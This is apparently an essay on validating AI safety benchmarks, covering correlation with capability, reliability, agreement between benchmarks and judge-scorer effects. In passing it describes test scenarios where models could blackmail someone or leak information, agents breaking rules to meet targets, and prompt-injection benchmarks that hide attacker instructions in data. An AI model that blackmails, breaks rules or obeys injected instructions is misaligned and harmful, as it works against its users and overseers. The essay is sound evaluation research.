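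The correlation with capability is less stable for jailbreaks and harmful behaviour by agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability by averaging standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. One test gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Avoiding these actions had a correlation of −0.44 with capability across 21 models, but only −0.16 after the team expanded the sample to 40. The 95% interval for the change includes zero, so the correlation may not have weakened.

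The correlation between jailbreak resistance and general capability was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60). In the 2024 study, all three jailbreak correlations were negative. Developers may since have made their more capable models harder to jailbreak, but the two studies also used different prompts and measures of capability, which could explain the change.

*PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between models' LMArena ratings and their tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, was less prone to such behaviour than most models with higher ratings. However, the correlation of 0.62 between LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and Ren and colleagues' capability score suggests that LMArena is a rather indirect measure of ability. The tendency towards dangerous behaviour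 could correlate more strongly with a better measure.

### How the scoring formula changes the result

Two ways of scoring the same answers can have very different correlations with capability. Ren and colleagues' clearest example is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

One study scored chat models' calibration on MMLU in two standard ways. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Root mean squared (RMS) calibration error groups answers given with the same confidence, compares each group's confidence with its accuracy, and takes the square root of the average squared gap. Lower is better for both, so the study reversed them to make higher scores better. Across models, the Brier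 score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, while RMS calibration error correlated at only 0.201. For image classifiers, the correlations were 0.985 and 0.152.

A little algebra explains the difference. To keep it simple, we count only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. Take all the answers a model gives with confidence *c*, and suppose that a fraction *a* of them are right. Each right answer adds (1 − *c*)² to the Brier score and each wrong one adds *c*², so the average is

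*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

The first term on the right is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Its average over all confidence levels is the squared RMS calibration error. The second term, called refinement, doesn't depend on whether the stated confidence is correct, and it shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Its calibration error is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.24. A second model is right 90% of the time but always states 100% confidence. Its calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.10. The second model scores far better despite its worse calibration, because its higher accuracy lowers the refinement term by 0.15 and its overconfidence adds only 0.01. When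 models differ widely in accuracy, differences in their Brier scores mostly reflect accuracy.

Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error for this reason. It isn't fully independent of accuracy either. On PIQA the correlation was 0.48, above their threshold for a low correlation. They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare several calibration methods on one model.

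Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in R-Judge, which asks models to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while specificity, the share of safe records labeled safe, correlated at only 0.16. When the team had tested only nine models, specificity's correlation with MMLU was 0.85, which would have led to the opposite conclusion.

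### What a high correlation shows

Ren and colleagues take a high correlation with capability as a sign that a benchmark probably measures general ability and not a separate safety property. They warn of the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things must differ because they have different names. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) go further, citing the study as evidence that safety scores often track general capability "rather than techniques that uniquely reduce risk". A correlation across models can't establish either conclusion alone.

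To begin with, even a high correlation leaves a lot unexplained. The square of 0.8 is 0.64, so a benchmark with a capability correlation of 0.8 has 36% of its variance left over. How much of that is useful depends on reliability. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.9, noise accounts for 10% of the variance and the other 26% is real variation between models that the capability score doesn't capture. If reliability is 0.7, noise accounts for 30% and only 6% remains. In general, the share of the leftover variance that would recur in a repeat measurement is

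(reliability − *r*²)/(1 − *r*²),

which is 72% in the first case and 17% in the second. This assumes that noise in the capability score is negligible. A benchmark author who reports a capability correlation without a reliability estimate leaves readers unable to tell these cases apart.

The correlation may also come from how developers train their models. shash42 raised this objection on LessWrong, noting that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. Suppose four models have capability scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each would score 50 on a safety benchmark without further training. A safety technique adds 20 points to any model's score, but the developer applies it only to the two most capable models. The safety scores are then 50, 50, 70 and 70, and their correlation with capability is 0.89, even though the technique caused every difference between them.

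A safety benchmark's correlation with capability depends on how the models were trained as well as on the benchmark. Ren and colleagues ran a separate analysis on 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into chat assistants. On the same test items, the correlation between capability and resisting human-written jailbreaks was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, it was −0.66 and −0.18.

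Wang and colleagues also examined the correlation between capability and safety within each of the six developers that had at least four models in the expanded sample. It was positive for some developers and negative for others, averaging −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. After the team adjusted for capability, the developer was associated with roughly 34% of the remaining variation in models' ranks for blackmail and leaking and 57% for jailbreaks. Each developer contributed few models, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that developers' choices caused these differences. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety scores measure only capability.

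In reply to shash42, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show causation and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks researchers choose. adamk also suggested calculating them only among models trained with similar techniques, which would partly address shash42's worry that an author could lower a benchmark's capability correlation by including more models with extra safety training.

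adamk nevertheless defended the correlations as a practical starting point for finding safety problems that will persist as models improve. The post by adamk and colleagues argues that problems closely tied to capability will shrink without special effort, so safety researchers should work on the others. This is a reasonable argument about priorities, provided the correlation holds for future models and the benchmark captures the problem. They acknowledge that either condition could fail. They also limit the argument to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and exclude those meant to detect whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

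adamk and colleagues' argument weakens the case for dismissing a safety benchmark because it correlates highly with capability. They say the ideal would be training methods that improve as many safety properties as possible along with capability. If developers found such methods, sound safety benchmarks would correlate highly with capability because the methods worked.

To test whether a safety technique works only by raising capability, researchers can train the same model with and without it and compare both the capability and safety scores. If safety improves and capability doesn't, the technique does something other than raise capability, even if the two scores are correlated across models. Ren and colleagues object to relying on comparisons within one model mainly because of incentives. They argue that researchers have often ignored norms for making such comparisons, and that once a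 benchmark becomes popular, developers will raise their scores by building more capable models. These are good reasons to report capability correlations, but they don't show what the benchmark measures.

### Low and negative correlations

A benchmark may correlate weakly with capability only because its scores are noisy. If its reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.8 with capability would appear as about 0.40, at the edge of what Ren and colleagues call low. They also say that a low correlation is not evidence of quality.

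It also helps to know how much the scores vary. Ren and colleagues note that models' scores on MACHIAVELLI differed little, which they describe as a low slope when plotted against capability. The commenter nostalgebraist objected that the slope adds only the spread of the benchmark's scores to the correlation, and that reporting the spread directly would be clearer. adamk agreed that this was more natural. A small spread makes it harder for a developer to advertise greater capability as a big safety improvement, but it also makes the benchmark more vulnerable to noise.

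A safety benchmark can also correlate negatively with capability. On WMDP, for example, a model that knows more about biology will usually get a worse safety score, because the knowledge is itself the hazard. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is unlikely to be used for safetywashing, since making a model more capable lowers its score. But the correlation is −0.88, so someone who already has capability scores can predict WMDP's ranking of these models about as well as if it were 0.88. The ranking could become more informative if some developers removed hazardous knowledge from their models and others didn't.

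The cause is less obvious for sycophancy. More capable models may be better at working out what a user wants to hear, or their training may reward agreement more effectively. The correlation with capability was about as strong in base models (−0.66) as in chat models, so chat training probably isn't the main cause.

### Removing capability from the scores

A capability correlation shows how much of a benchmark's ranking ability predicts, but not whether the remainder resembles other safety benchmarks. Partial correlation addresses this by comparing the parts of two benchmarks that capability doesn't explain. If the benchmarks correlate with each other at *r*₁₂ and with capability at *r*₁ and *r*₂, their partial correlation is

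(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂)/√((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

Suppose two honesty benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.7, and each correlates with general capability at 0.8. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, so nearly all their agreement could come from general capability. If each correlated with capability at only 0.3, the partial correlation would be about 0.67.

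Desai and colleagues didn't remove general ability from their main comparisons, but they suggest that future studies do so using the first principal component of all the benchmarks' correlations. For testing a safety benchmark, using only ability benchmarks, as Ren and colleagues did, is better because a component calculated from all benchmarks may include part of what the safety benchmarks have in common. Subtracting that component would make the safety benchmarks look less alike than they are.

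The adjustment depends on how well capability is measured. Wang and colleagues point out that MMLU and GPQA test static knowledge, not tool use or planning. Two benchmarks for agents could therefore still correlate after the adjustment because both require good planning. Noise in the capability measure has a similar effect, which is one reason Westfall and Yarkoni found so many false positives. The adjustment can also remove too much. If developers give their most capable models the most safety training, subtracting capability will also subtract some of the effect of that training.

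## Comparing the benchmark with existing safety benchmarks

After checking a new safety benchmark against general capability, its developers should compare it with other safety benchmarks. Under Campbell and Fiske's two standards, a new honesty benchmark should correlate more strongly with existing honesty benchmarks than with benchmarks of refusal, bias or reasoning. The honesty label is plausible if the correlations average 0.6 with other honesty benchmarks and 0.2 with everything else, but the scores don't support that label if both averages are 0.6.

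To add information, a new benchmark must also not agree too closely with existing benchmarks for the same construct. If its correlation with one of them is close to 1 after correcting for noise, the two rank this set of models the same way, and an evaluator comparing those models needs only one of the benchmarks.

### What agreement and disagreement can mean

Researchers interpret agreement between benchmarks in opposite ways. Qian and colleagues treat it as a sign of quality, scoring each ability benchmark partly by its average correlation with others in the same field and calling an average above 0.7 high. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers who claim their benchmark measures something distinctive use low agreement as evidence. It also cites Liu and colleagues (2021), who found so much agreement among question-answering datasets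 that they saw no need for more.

Agreement is a poor guide to quality even in Qian and colleagues' results. AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, had the lowest average agreement of their 15 benchmarks (0.52) but the highest overall quality score. It separated the models well, and larger models in a family rarely failed problems that smaller ones solved.

Low agreement with benchmarks of the same construct is even harder to interpret. The new benchmark may be noisy or faulty, the construct may be so vague that each benchmark tests something different, or the new benchmark may cover a real facet that earlier ones missed. Its reliability and the agreement among the existing benchmarks help separate these explanations. Suppose three reliable honesty benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.8, and a new one with a reliability of 0.9 correlates with each of them at 0.3. Noise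 can't explain a gap that large, so the next step is to check whether the new benchmark's items cover a missing facet of honesty or something else. If the three existing benchmarks correlate with one another at only 0.3, the new one is no more distinctive than they are, and the most likely problem is that "honesty" is too vague.

### Agreement within and between constructs

Desai and colleagues carried out the largest such comparison of safety benchmarks. To group their 56 benchmarks by construct, they copied the phrases each paper uses to describe what its benchmark measures, used HELM's categories where these existed, and grouped the rest by similarity. This produced four ability constructs (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety constructs (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). Safety detection means recognising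 unsafe text rather than declining to write it.

Some of these groups combine benchmarks that measure different things, so two sound benchmarks in the same group could give conflicting results. The ethics group consists of ETHICS, which tests knowledge of common moral norms, and MoralChoice, which examines the moral beliefs that models express. The unsafe behaviour group includes WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge and a sycophancy test.

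The team ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark, with no worked examples in the prompts. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for each pair of the 48 benchmarks that passed their quality checks. They then averaged the correlations separately for pairs with the same construct and pairs with different constructs.

Ability benchmarks that measure the same construct were consistently correlated with each other. Correlations between safety benchmarks were 0.29 lower on average. Correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias benchmarks varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. A correlation of 0.1 between a new bias benchmark and an older one is therefore not unusual.

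Ability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because pairs from different ability constructs correlated as strongly as pairs from the same one (an average difference of 0.00, excluding summarisation). The rankings give no basis for treating reasoning and knowledge as separate. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild*, a study of 32 models and 89 benchmarks, also found uniformly high correlations between models' scores. In a second comparison, it finds the words in ordinary text for which a model's prediction accuracy helps predict its score on each benchmark. Benchmarks that share few of these words may draw on different training material even if they rank models alike.

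Both of Desai and colleagues' main findings held when they split the models by release date. The gap in agreement between ability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so it isn't confined to older models. Their other finding, that ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks resemble ability benchmarks more than they resemble other safety benchmarks, is much weaker. Ignoring sign, their average correlation with ability benchmarks was only 0.04 higher than with other safety benchmarks. The difference was 0.04 among older models and 0.06 among newer ones, and the team counted any difference above zero as a successful replication.

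Desai and colleagues think a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts, so they don't take weak agreement between safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are badly made. They didn't correct the correlations for noise, so less reliable scores could partly explain why safety benchmarks agree with each other less than ability benchmarks do. Some of the agreement that remains comes from shared question formats and scorers rather than shared constructs.

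### Agent safety and categories of harm

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, seem to agree even less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 12 recent models on four of them:

- AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks;
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which hide an attacker's instructions in the data that an agent reads;
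- ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets.

Overall agreement among the four rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. *W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the tested models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues consider this consistent with four independent dimensions of safety. However, InjecAgent's attacks never succeeded against ten of the 11 models and succeeded only once in 50 attempts against the other, so that benchmark provided almost no ranking to compare. On AgentHarm, every model except Grok scored between 4% and 20% on 50 tasks, and the 95% intervals of even the best and worst of these ten overlap. AgentDojo's ranking seems more reliable, because four of its settings, such as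 banking and travel, gave similar results. The study is good evidence that one of these benchmarks can't replace another, but weak evidence about how many dimensions safety has.

Wang and colleagues had more reliable scores, with an estimated split-half reliability of at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but the three benchmarks still ranked 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but the worst specificity on R-Judge, where it labeled nearly all harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may inflate a weak model's score.

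Their results also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Across the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless actions and refusing harmful ones. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a positive or negative correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

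One pair of benchmarks did agree. After the team removed the effect of general knowledge, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 (with a wide 95% interval, from 0.17 to 0.97) with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that they combined with jailbreaks. Both benchmarks measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so we would expect their scores to correlate if they work as intended. The others may disagree because "agent safety" covers too many behaviours to be one construct.

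Two benchmarks' total scores can also correlate highly even if neither benchmark distinguishes one kind of harm from another. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tests for this by calculating how well different benchmarks agree on each harm category and how well that category agrees with others in the same benchmark. For fraud and deception, the category with the strongest evidence, average agreement was 0.842 between benchmarks and 0.813 with other categories in the same benchmark. A model's fraud score on one benchmark therefore predicted its fraud score on another only slightly better than it predicted its scores for other harms on the first. An author who claims to measure resistance to fraud should report both figures.

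### One shared trait or two

Rankings based on total scores ignore which items each model passed. Desai and colleagues' item-level test, which compares one shared trait with two separate ones, uses this information. It assumes that a model with trait level *θ* passes an item of difficulty *b* with probability

1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)).

A model passes an item half the time when its trait level equals the item's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its level is one unit higher.

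Suppose model P has a level of 2 on benchmark A and 0 on benchmark B, while model Q has the reverse. On an item from A with a difficulty of 1, P has a 73% chance of passing and Q has a 27% chance. If we give each model a single level for both benchmarks, both get a level of about 1, and we predict a 50% chance for each. Separate levels predict the answers better because they capture P's advantage on A and Q's on B. If each model had the same level on A as on B, separate levels would not improve the predictions.

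The team applied this test to every pair of the 37 benchmarks whose items had pass-or-fail results:

1. Drop random items from the larger benchmark until the two are the same size.
2. Hide 20% of the answers.
3. Estimate trait levels and difficulties from the other 80%, once with a shared trait and once with separate traits.
4. Predict the hidden answers and compare the accuracy of the two versions, measured by AUC.
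5. Repeat with ten different sets of hidden answers and average the results.

Hiding answers matters because separate traits will nearly always fit the visible answers better, even if the extra flexibility only captures noise.

Separate traits raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for benchmarks with the same ability construct and 0.032 for those with the same safety construct. Pairs of refusal benchmarks averaged 0.021, so some other safety constructs must have been less coherent. The gain from pairing a knowledge benchmark with a reasoning benchmark was 0.011, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. This supports the conclusion from the rankings that knowledge and reasoning can't be told apart.

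The reported 95% interval for the safety gain, 0.0319 to 0.0326, is misleadingly narrow because it comes from resampling items while keeping the same 53 models. A different set of models could give a result well outside it. Anyone who uses this method should also resample model families.

Anyone comparing benchmarks this way should also check the direction of the scores. If models that do well on one benchmark do badly on the other, a single trait can't describe both, so even exact opposites would appear to need two traits. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe behaviour scores before comparing them with ability. The method also assumes that each benchmark measures only one thing. If a new benchmark combines honesty and refusal items, a large gain could come from the mixture rather than from a new trait.

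### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

Desai and colleagues also tested whether individual benchmarks belonged with another construct. Their relabelling statistic is a benchmark's average absolute correlation with the other construct's benchmarks minus its average absolute correlation with those of its own construct. Suppose a fairness benchmark, whose own construct is bias, correlates at −0.5, −0.4 and −0.6 with three knowledge benchmarks, and at 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 with three other bias benchmarks. The statistic is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A positive value means that the benchmark is more closely related to the other construct than to its own.

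For DecodingTrust-Fair, which the team had labeled a bias benchmark, the statistic was 0.14 towards knowledge, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.24. Each item lists a person's attributes, including race, gender, age and education, and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The benchmark compares how often a model predicts a high income for different groups and gives a worse score for a bigger gap. A model that knows more about real income inequality may predict bigger gaps, which would explain why the benchmark correlates negatively with knowledge tests.

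This explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The team tested knowledge as the alternative because their full set of correlations had already shown that it was closely related to DecodingTrust-Fair. Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it makes a positive result more likely. The statistic was 0.14 in both the older and newer models, but both groups had contributed to the original pattern. It would be better to choose the alternative construct using one set of models and test it on another.

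The statistic also depends on how well the benchmarks in the original group correlate with one another. Bias benchmarks correlate poorly, so a bias benchmark's average correlation with its own group will often be low, and even a moderate correlation with another construct can be higher. That result is a good reason to inspect the benchmark's items, but it doesn't show that the new label is right. For example, a benchmark whose scores fall as models know more isn't a useful knowledge test, even if the correlation is strong.

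### How the design of the comparison changes the answer

About a third of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared their results with those of similar benchmarks. The purpose is often to show that a cheaper benchmark can replace an expensive one. For example, *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (Imajo, Hirano and colleagues, 2025) introduces 50 questions in Japanese with a scoring method based on word patterns and simple rules. Its main evidence is a strong correlation with ratings by GPT-4o, a much more expensive scorer. High agreement is the right goal for a substitute, but it would count against a claim that the benchmark measures something new.

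Perlitz and colleagues examined how comparisons between benchmarks depend on choices that researchers rarely justify. They used results for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks, which mostly measure general ability. They report agreement mainly as Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

#### The reference benchmark

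Authors usually compare a new benchmark with only one or two others. AlpacaEval 2, which rates chat models' answers, had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are meant to measure similar abilities. An author could therefore claim either agreement or novelty by choosing which comparison to report.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining all suitable reference benchmarks into one by averaging each model's win rate, the share of other models it beats. Authors can also test how much a result depends on any one source by leaving out each source in turn. *RehearsalBench* did this with the four sources of its real company changes. The correlation was 0.92 with all four sources and as low as 0.73 with one left out.

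#### The models

When Perlitz and colleagues used only a few models, the results depended heavily on which ones they picked. The standard deviation of tau across random sets of models approached 0.25, and the agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they compared. Agreement was also lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among models from the whole range. They therefore suggest reporting agreement for small groups of similar models as well as for a broad sample. Their minimum of ten models is too low for a claim of novelty, because confidence intervals are wide for small samples.

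#### The correlation measure

The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on the measure used. The two refusal benchmarks in the five-model table at the start have a score correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90. Their Kendall's tau is 0.8, because they put nine of the ten pairs of models in the same order and one in the opposite order (0.9 − 0.1). Across many pairs of benchmarks, Perlitz and colleagues found that the score correlation was roughly 0.21 + 0.86 × tau, so a tau of 0.7 corresponds to a score correlation of about 0.81. Yet Liu and colleagues (2021) applied a threshold of 0.8 to both rank and score correlations, while Sun and colleagues (2023) used 0.7 for rank correlations.

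Perlitz and colleagues compare a new benchmark's agreement with the combined reference to that of its peers, instead of using a fixed threshold. They count a benchmark as disagreeing if its correlation with the reference is more than one standard deviation below the peer average. Suppose other benchmarks correlate with the reference at 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A new benchmark at 0.60 would be 1.5 standard deviations below average and so would count as disagreeing. The standard deviation of their results fell from 0.31 to 0.10 when they used the combined reference, at least ten randomly selected models and peer-based thresholds together.

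The peer-based threshold works less well when the peer benchmarks disagree, as safety benchmarks often do. If refusal benchmarks correlated with their combined reference at 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30, a new one with a correlation of 0.15 would still count as agreeing. An author should report the peers' average and spread alongside the verdict.

### Testing whether the remainder is repeatable

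A benchmark may correlate only moderately with each existing benchmark and still be predictable from several of them together. To test a method for predicting missing scores, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known results. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the true score. This doesn't show that those 35 are redundant, because predictions can have low percentage errors without ranking the models correctly. If every model scores between 70 and 90 on a benchmark, always guessing 80 gives errors below 15% without distinguishing any of the models.

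A stricter check removes what existing scores predict and tests whether the remainder would recur with different items. Regression finds the weighted combination of existing scores that best predicts the new ones, and the remainder is each model's actual score minus its predicted score. If the remainder reflects a stable difference between models rather than noise, then when the new benchmark is split in half, the same models will score above or below their predictions on both halves.

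The regression should include only a few predictors. With 53 models, using all 48 benchmarks that Desai and colleagues retained would explain about 48/52, or 92%, of the variation even in random scores, because a regression with that many weights can fit almost any set of 53 scores. A reasonable choice is one capability score and each model's average score on existing benchmarks of the same construct.

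The table shows eight imaginary models. "Existing refusal" is each model's average score on older refusal benchmarks. An author has randomly split the new refusal benchmark's items into two halves.

| Model | Capability | Existing refusal | New, half 1 | New, half 2 | Predicted | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 48 | 50 | 44 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 58 | 58 | 64 | −6 | −6 |
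| C | 50 | 60 | 43 | 47 | 48 | −5 | −1 |
| D | 50 | 80 | 75 | 69 | 68 | 7 | 1 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 58 | 54 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| F | 60 | 80 | 68 | 70 | 72 | −4 | −2 |
| G | 70 | 60 | 51 | 49 | 56 | −5 | −7 |
| H | 70 | 80 | 79 | 83 | 76 | 3 | 7 |

Capability and existing refusal are uncorrelated here, so we can find each weight separately. For capability, we subtract the average of 55 from each model's capability score, multiply by its score on half 1 and add the products, which gives 400. Dividing by the sum of the squared differences from 55, which is 1,000, gives a weight of 0.4. The same steps for existing refusal give 800/800 = 1. Both halves happen to have the same weights and the same average of 60, so the prediction for either half is

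60 + 0.4 × (capability − 55) + 1 × (existing refusal − 70).

With real data, the predictors will usually be correlated, and statistical software can estimate all the weights at once. The predictions for the two halves will usually differ too.

To correlate the remainders from the two halves, we multiply each model's two remainders and add the products, which gives 148. The squared remainders add up to 212 for half 1 and 180 for half 2, so the correlation is 148/√(212 × 180), or 0.76. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.86 for the full benchmark's remainder.

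The two existing measures explain 85% of the variation in the full benchmark's scores. Of the remaining 15%, 86% seems to be repeatable, so about 13% of the total variation reflects stable differences that the existing scores miss.

Eight models are far too few to rely on this result. We use Fisher's method to calculate a 95% interval for the correlation between remainders, subtracting one more from the number of models for each of the two predictors. The margin on Fisher's transformed scale is therefore 1.96/√(8 − 3 − 2), and the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.97 after converting back to a correlation. With 53 independent models and the same correlation, it would run from 0.61 to 0.85.

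Wang and colleagues used both parts of this method, but separately. They removed capability before correlating safety benchmarks with other outcomes, and they estimated split-half reliability for the original scores by averaging 50 random splits. Averaging is sensible because a single split can give a high estimate by chance. They also kept different jailbreak versions of the same request in the same half. Otherwise, both halves would contain the same requests, and a model's reaction to a few unusual ones could look like a stable trait.

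#### Noise in the existing scores

Noise in the existing benchmarks can make this check give a false positive. Suppose a new benchmark with a reliability of 0.9 measures exactly the same trait as an existing one with a reliability of 0.7. The existing scores explain only 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, of the variation in the new ones. Of the remaining 37%, 10 percentage points are noise in the new scores and 27 are repeatable. This remainder would have a reliability of 0.27/0.37, or 0.73, even though the new benchmark measures no new trait. The new benchmark would still help measure the old trait more accurately.

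Westfall and Yarkoni identified this problem in psychology. Here, correcting the correlation for noise gives 0.79/√(0.9 × 0.7), or about 1, so noise alone could explain why the benchmarks appear to differ. Averaging several existing benchmarks also reduces the noise in the comparison. The author can also treat each existing refusal benchmark as if it were new and compare it with the rest. If their remainders are as large and repeatable as the new benchmark's, the new benchmark is no more distinctive than they are.

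Splitting the items also can't detect an error that affects both halves. If a judge model wrongly counts long, cautious answers as refusals, models that write such answers will score higher than predicted on both halves, and the author may mistake the judge's error for a new safety trait.

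## Ruling out effects of the scorer and the question format

Two benchmarks that measure different things can also look redundant if both use a judge model that misclassifies long, cautious answers as refusals. Models that write such answers will score well on both. Agreement that comes from a shared format or scorer rather than a shared construct is called a method effect.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

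Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table for detecting method effects. Researchers measure at least two constructs, each with at least two methods, and correlate all the results. For example, a researcher could measure both refusal and honesty with multiple-choice questions and with free answers that a judge model scores.

| | Refusal, multiple choice | Honesty, multiple choice | Refusal, judge | Honesty, judge |
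|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Honesty, multiple choice | 0.56 | (0.80) | | |
| Refusal, judge | 0.30 | 0.06 | (0.80) | |
| Honesty, judge | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.56 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. As Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains, they replace each measure's correlation with itself, which would always be 1.

For this example, we assumed that 30% of the variation in each measure comes from the construct, 50% from the method and 20% from noise, and that the refusal and honesty constructs correlate at 0.2. The two honesty measures share only the construct, so they correlate at 0.30. Honesty and refusal measures scored by the same judge correlate at 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.56. Measures that differ in both construct and method correlate at 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06.

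The two honesty benchmarks measure exactly the same honesty, which is only weakly related to refusal. But the judge-scored one correlates at only 0.30 with the multiple-choice one, so a reader could mistakenly conclude that it measures a new dimension of honesty. Correcting for noise raises the correlation only to 0.38, because the method's influence recurs in every repeat and so counts as reliable variation. A reader could also mistake the judge-scored benchmark for a redundant one because it correlates at 0.56 with the refusal benchmark.

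Measures of the same construct that use different methods should correlate well above zero. They should also correlate more strongly than measures that differ in both construct and method, and more strongly than measures of different constructs that share a method. In the matrix, their correlation is 0.30, which is higher than the 0.06 for measures that differ in both but lower than the 0.56 for measures that share only a method, so they fail the last requirement. If the construct accounted for 50% of the variation and the method for 30%, the three correlations would be 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, and the measures would pass.

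Benchmarks rarely come in such neat sets, but a researcher can create one by recombining the parts of existing benchmarks.

### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* separated the prompts of HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions from their scorers. Each scorer consists of a judge model, its instructions and a scale. The researchers then applied every scorer to the answers to every set of prompts. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers.

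They tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models, altered to stop them refusing, and six that others had trained further, some for fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer, so differences between scorers can't come from differences in the answers. The table shows how much the scorers disagreed on answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

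| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Share of answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some level of answer | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | Answering specifically and convincingly | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | Violating a usage policy, at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale | about 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Giving specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

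The exact figure for the ForbiddenQuestions scorer was 0.974, and its scores were near the ceiling on the other prompts too. The researchers left it out of analyses that depended on telling models apart. A new benchmark would probably have a low correlation with the original form of ForbiddenQuestions, simply because the old scorer gives almost every model the same score.

The researchers calculated how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed the scorer and kept the prompts fixed, and vice versa. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when they changed the scorer and 0.099 when they changed the prompts. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. Chance alone would produce eight or more such models 29% of the time, but the researchers' test also used the size of the differences and gave a one-sided *p* of 0.05, a result they call suggestive.

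A scorer that adds 20 points to every model's unsafe rate does not change the models' ranking, so even a conclusive result would not show that scorers matter more when deciding whether a benchmark measures something new.

#### Rankings of models

The rankings were stable at the extremes. Gemma 2 9B was always among the three safest models, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, a model's rank depended much more on the combination of prompts and scorer. The finance model WiroAI-Finance moved across nine rank positions, and two other specialised models moved across six.

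If the comparison includes abliterated models, almost any two refusal benchmarks will correlate highly, because every benchmark's prompts and scorer will identify those models as unsafe. Repeating the calculation without them is useful because most users are choosing among models with less extreme scores.

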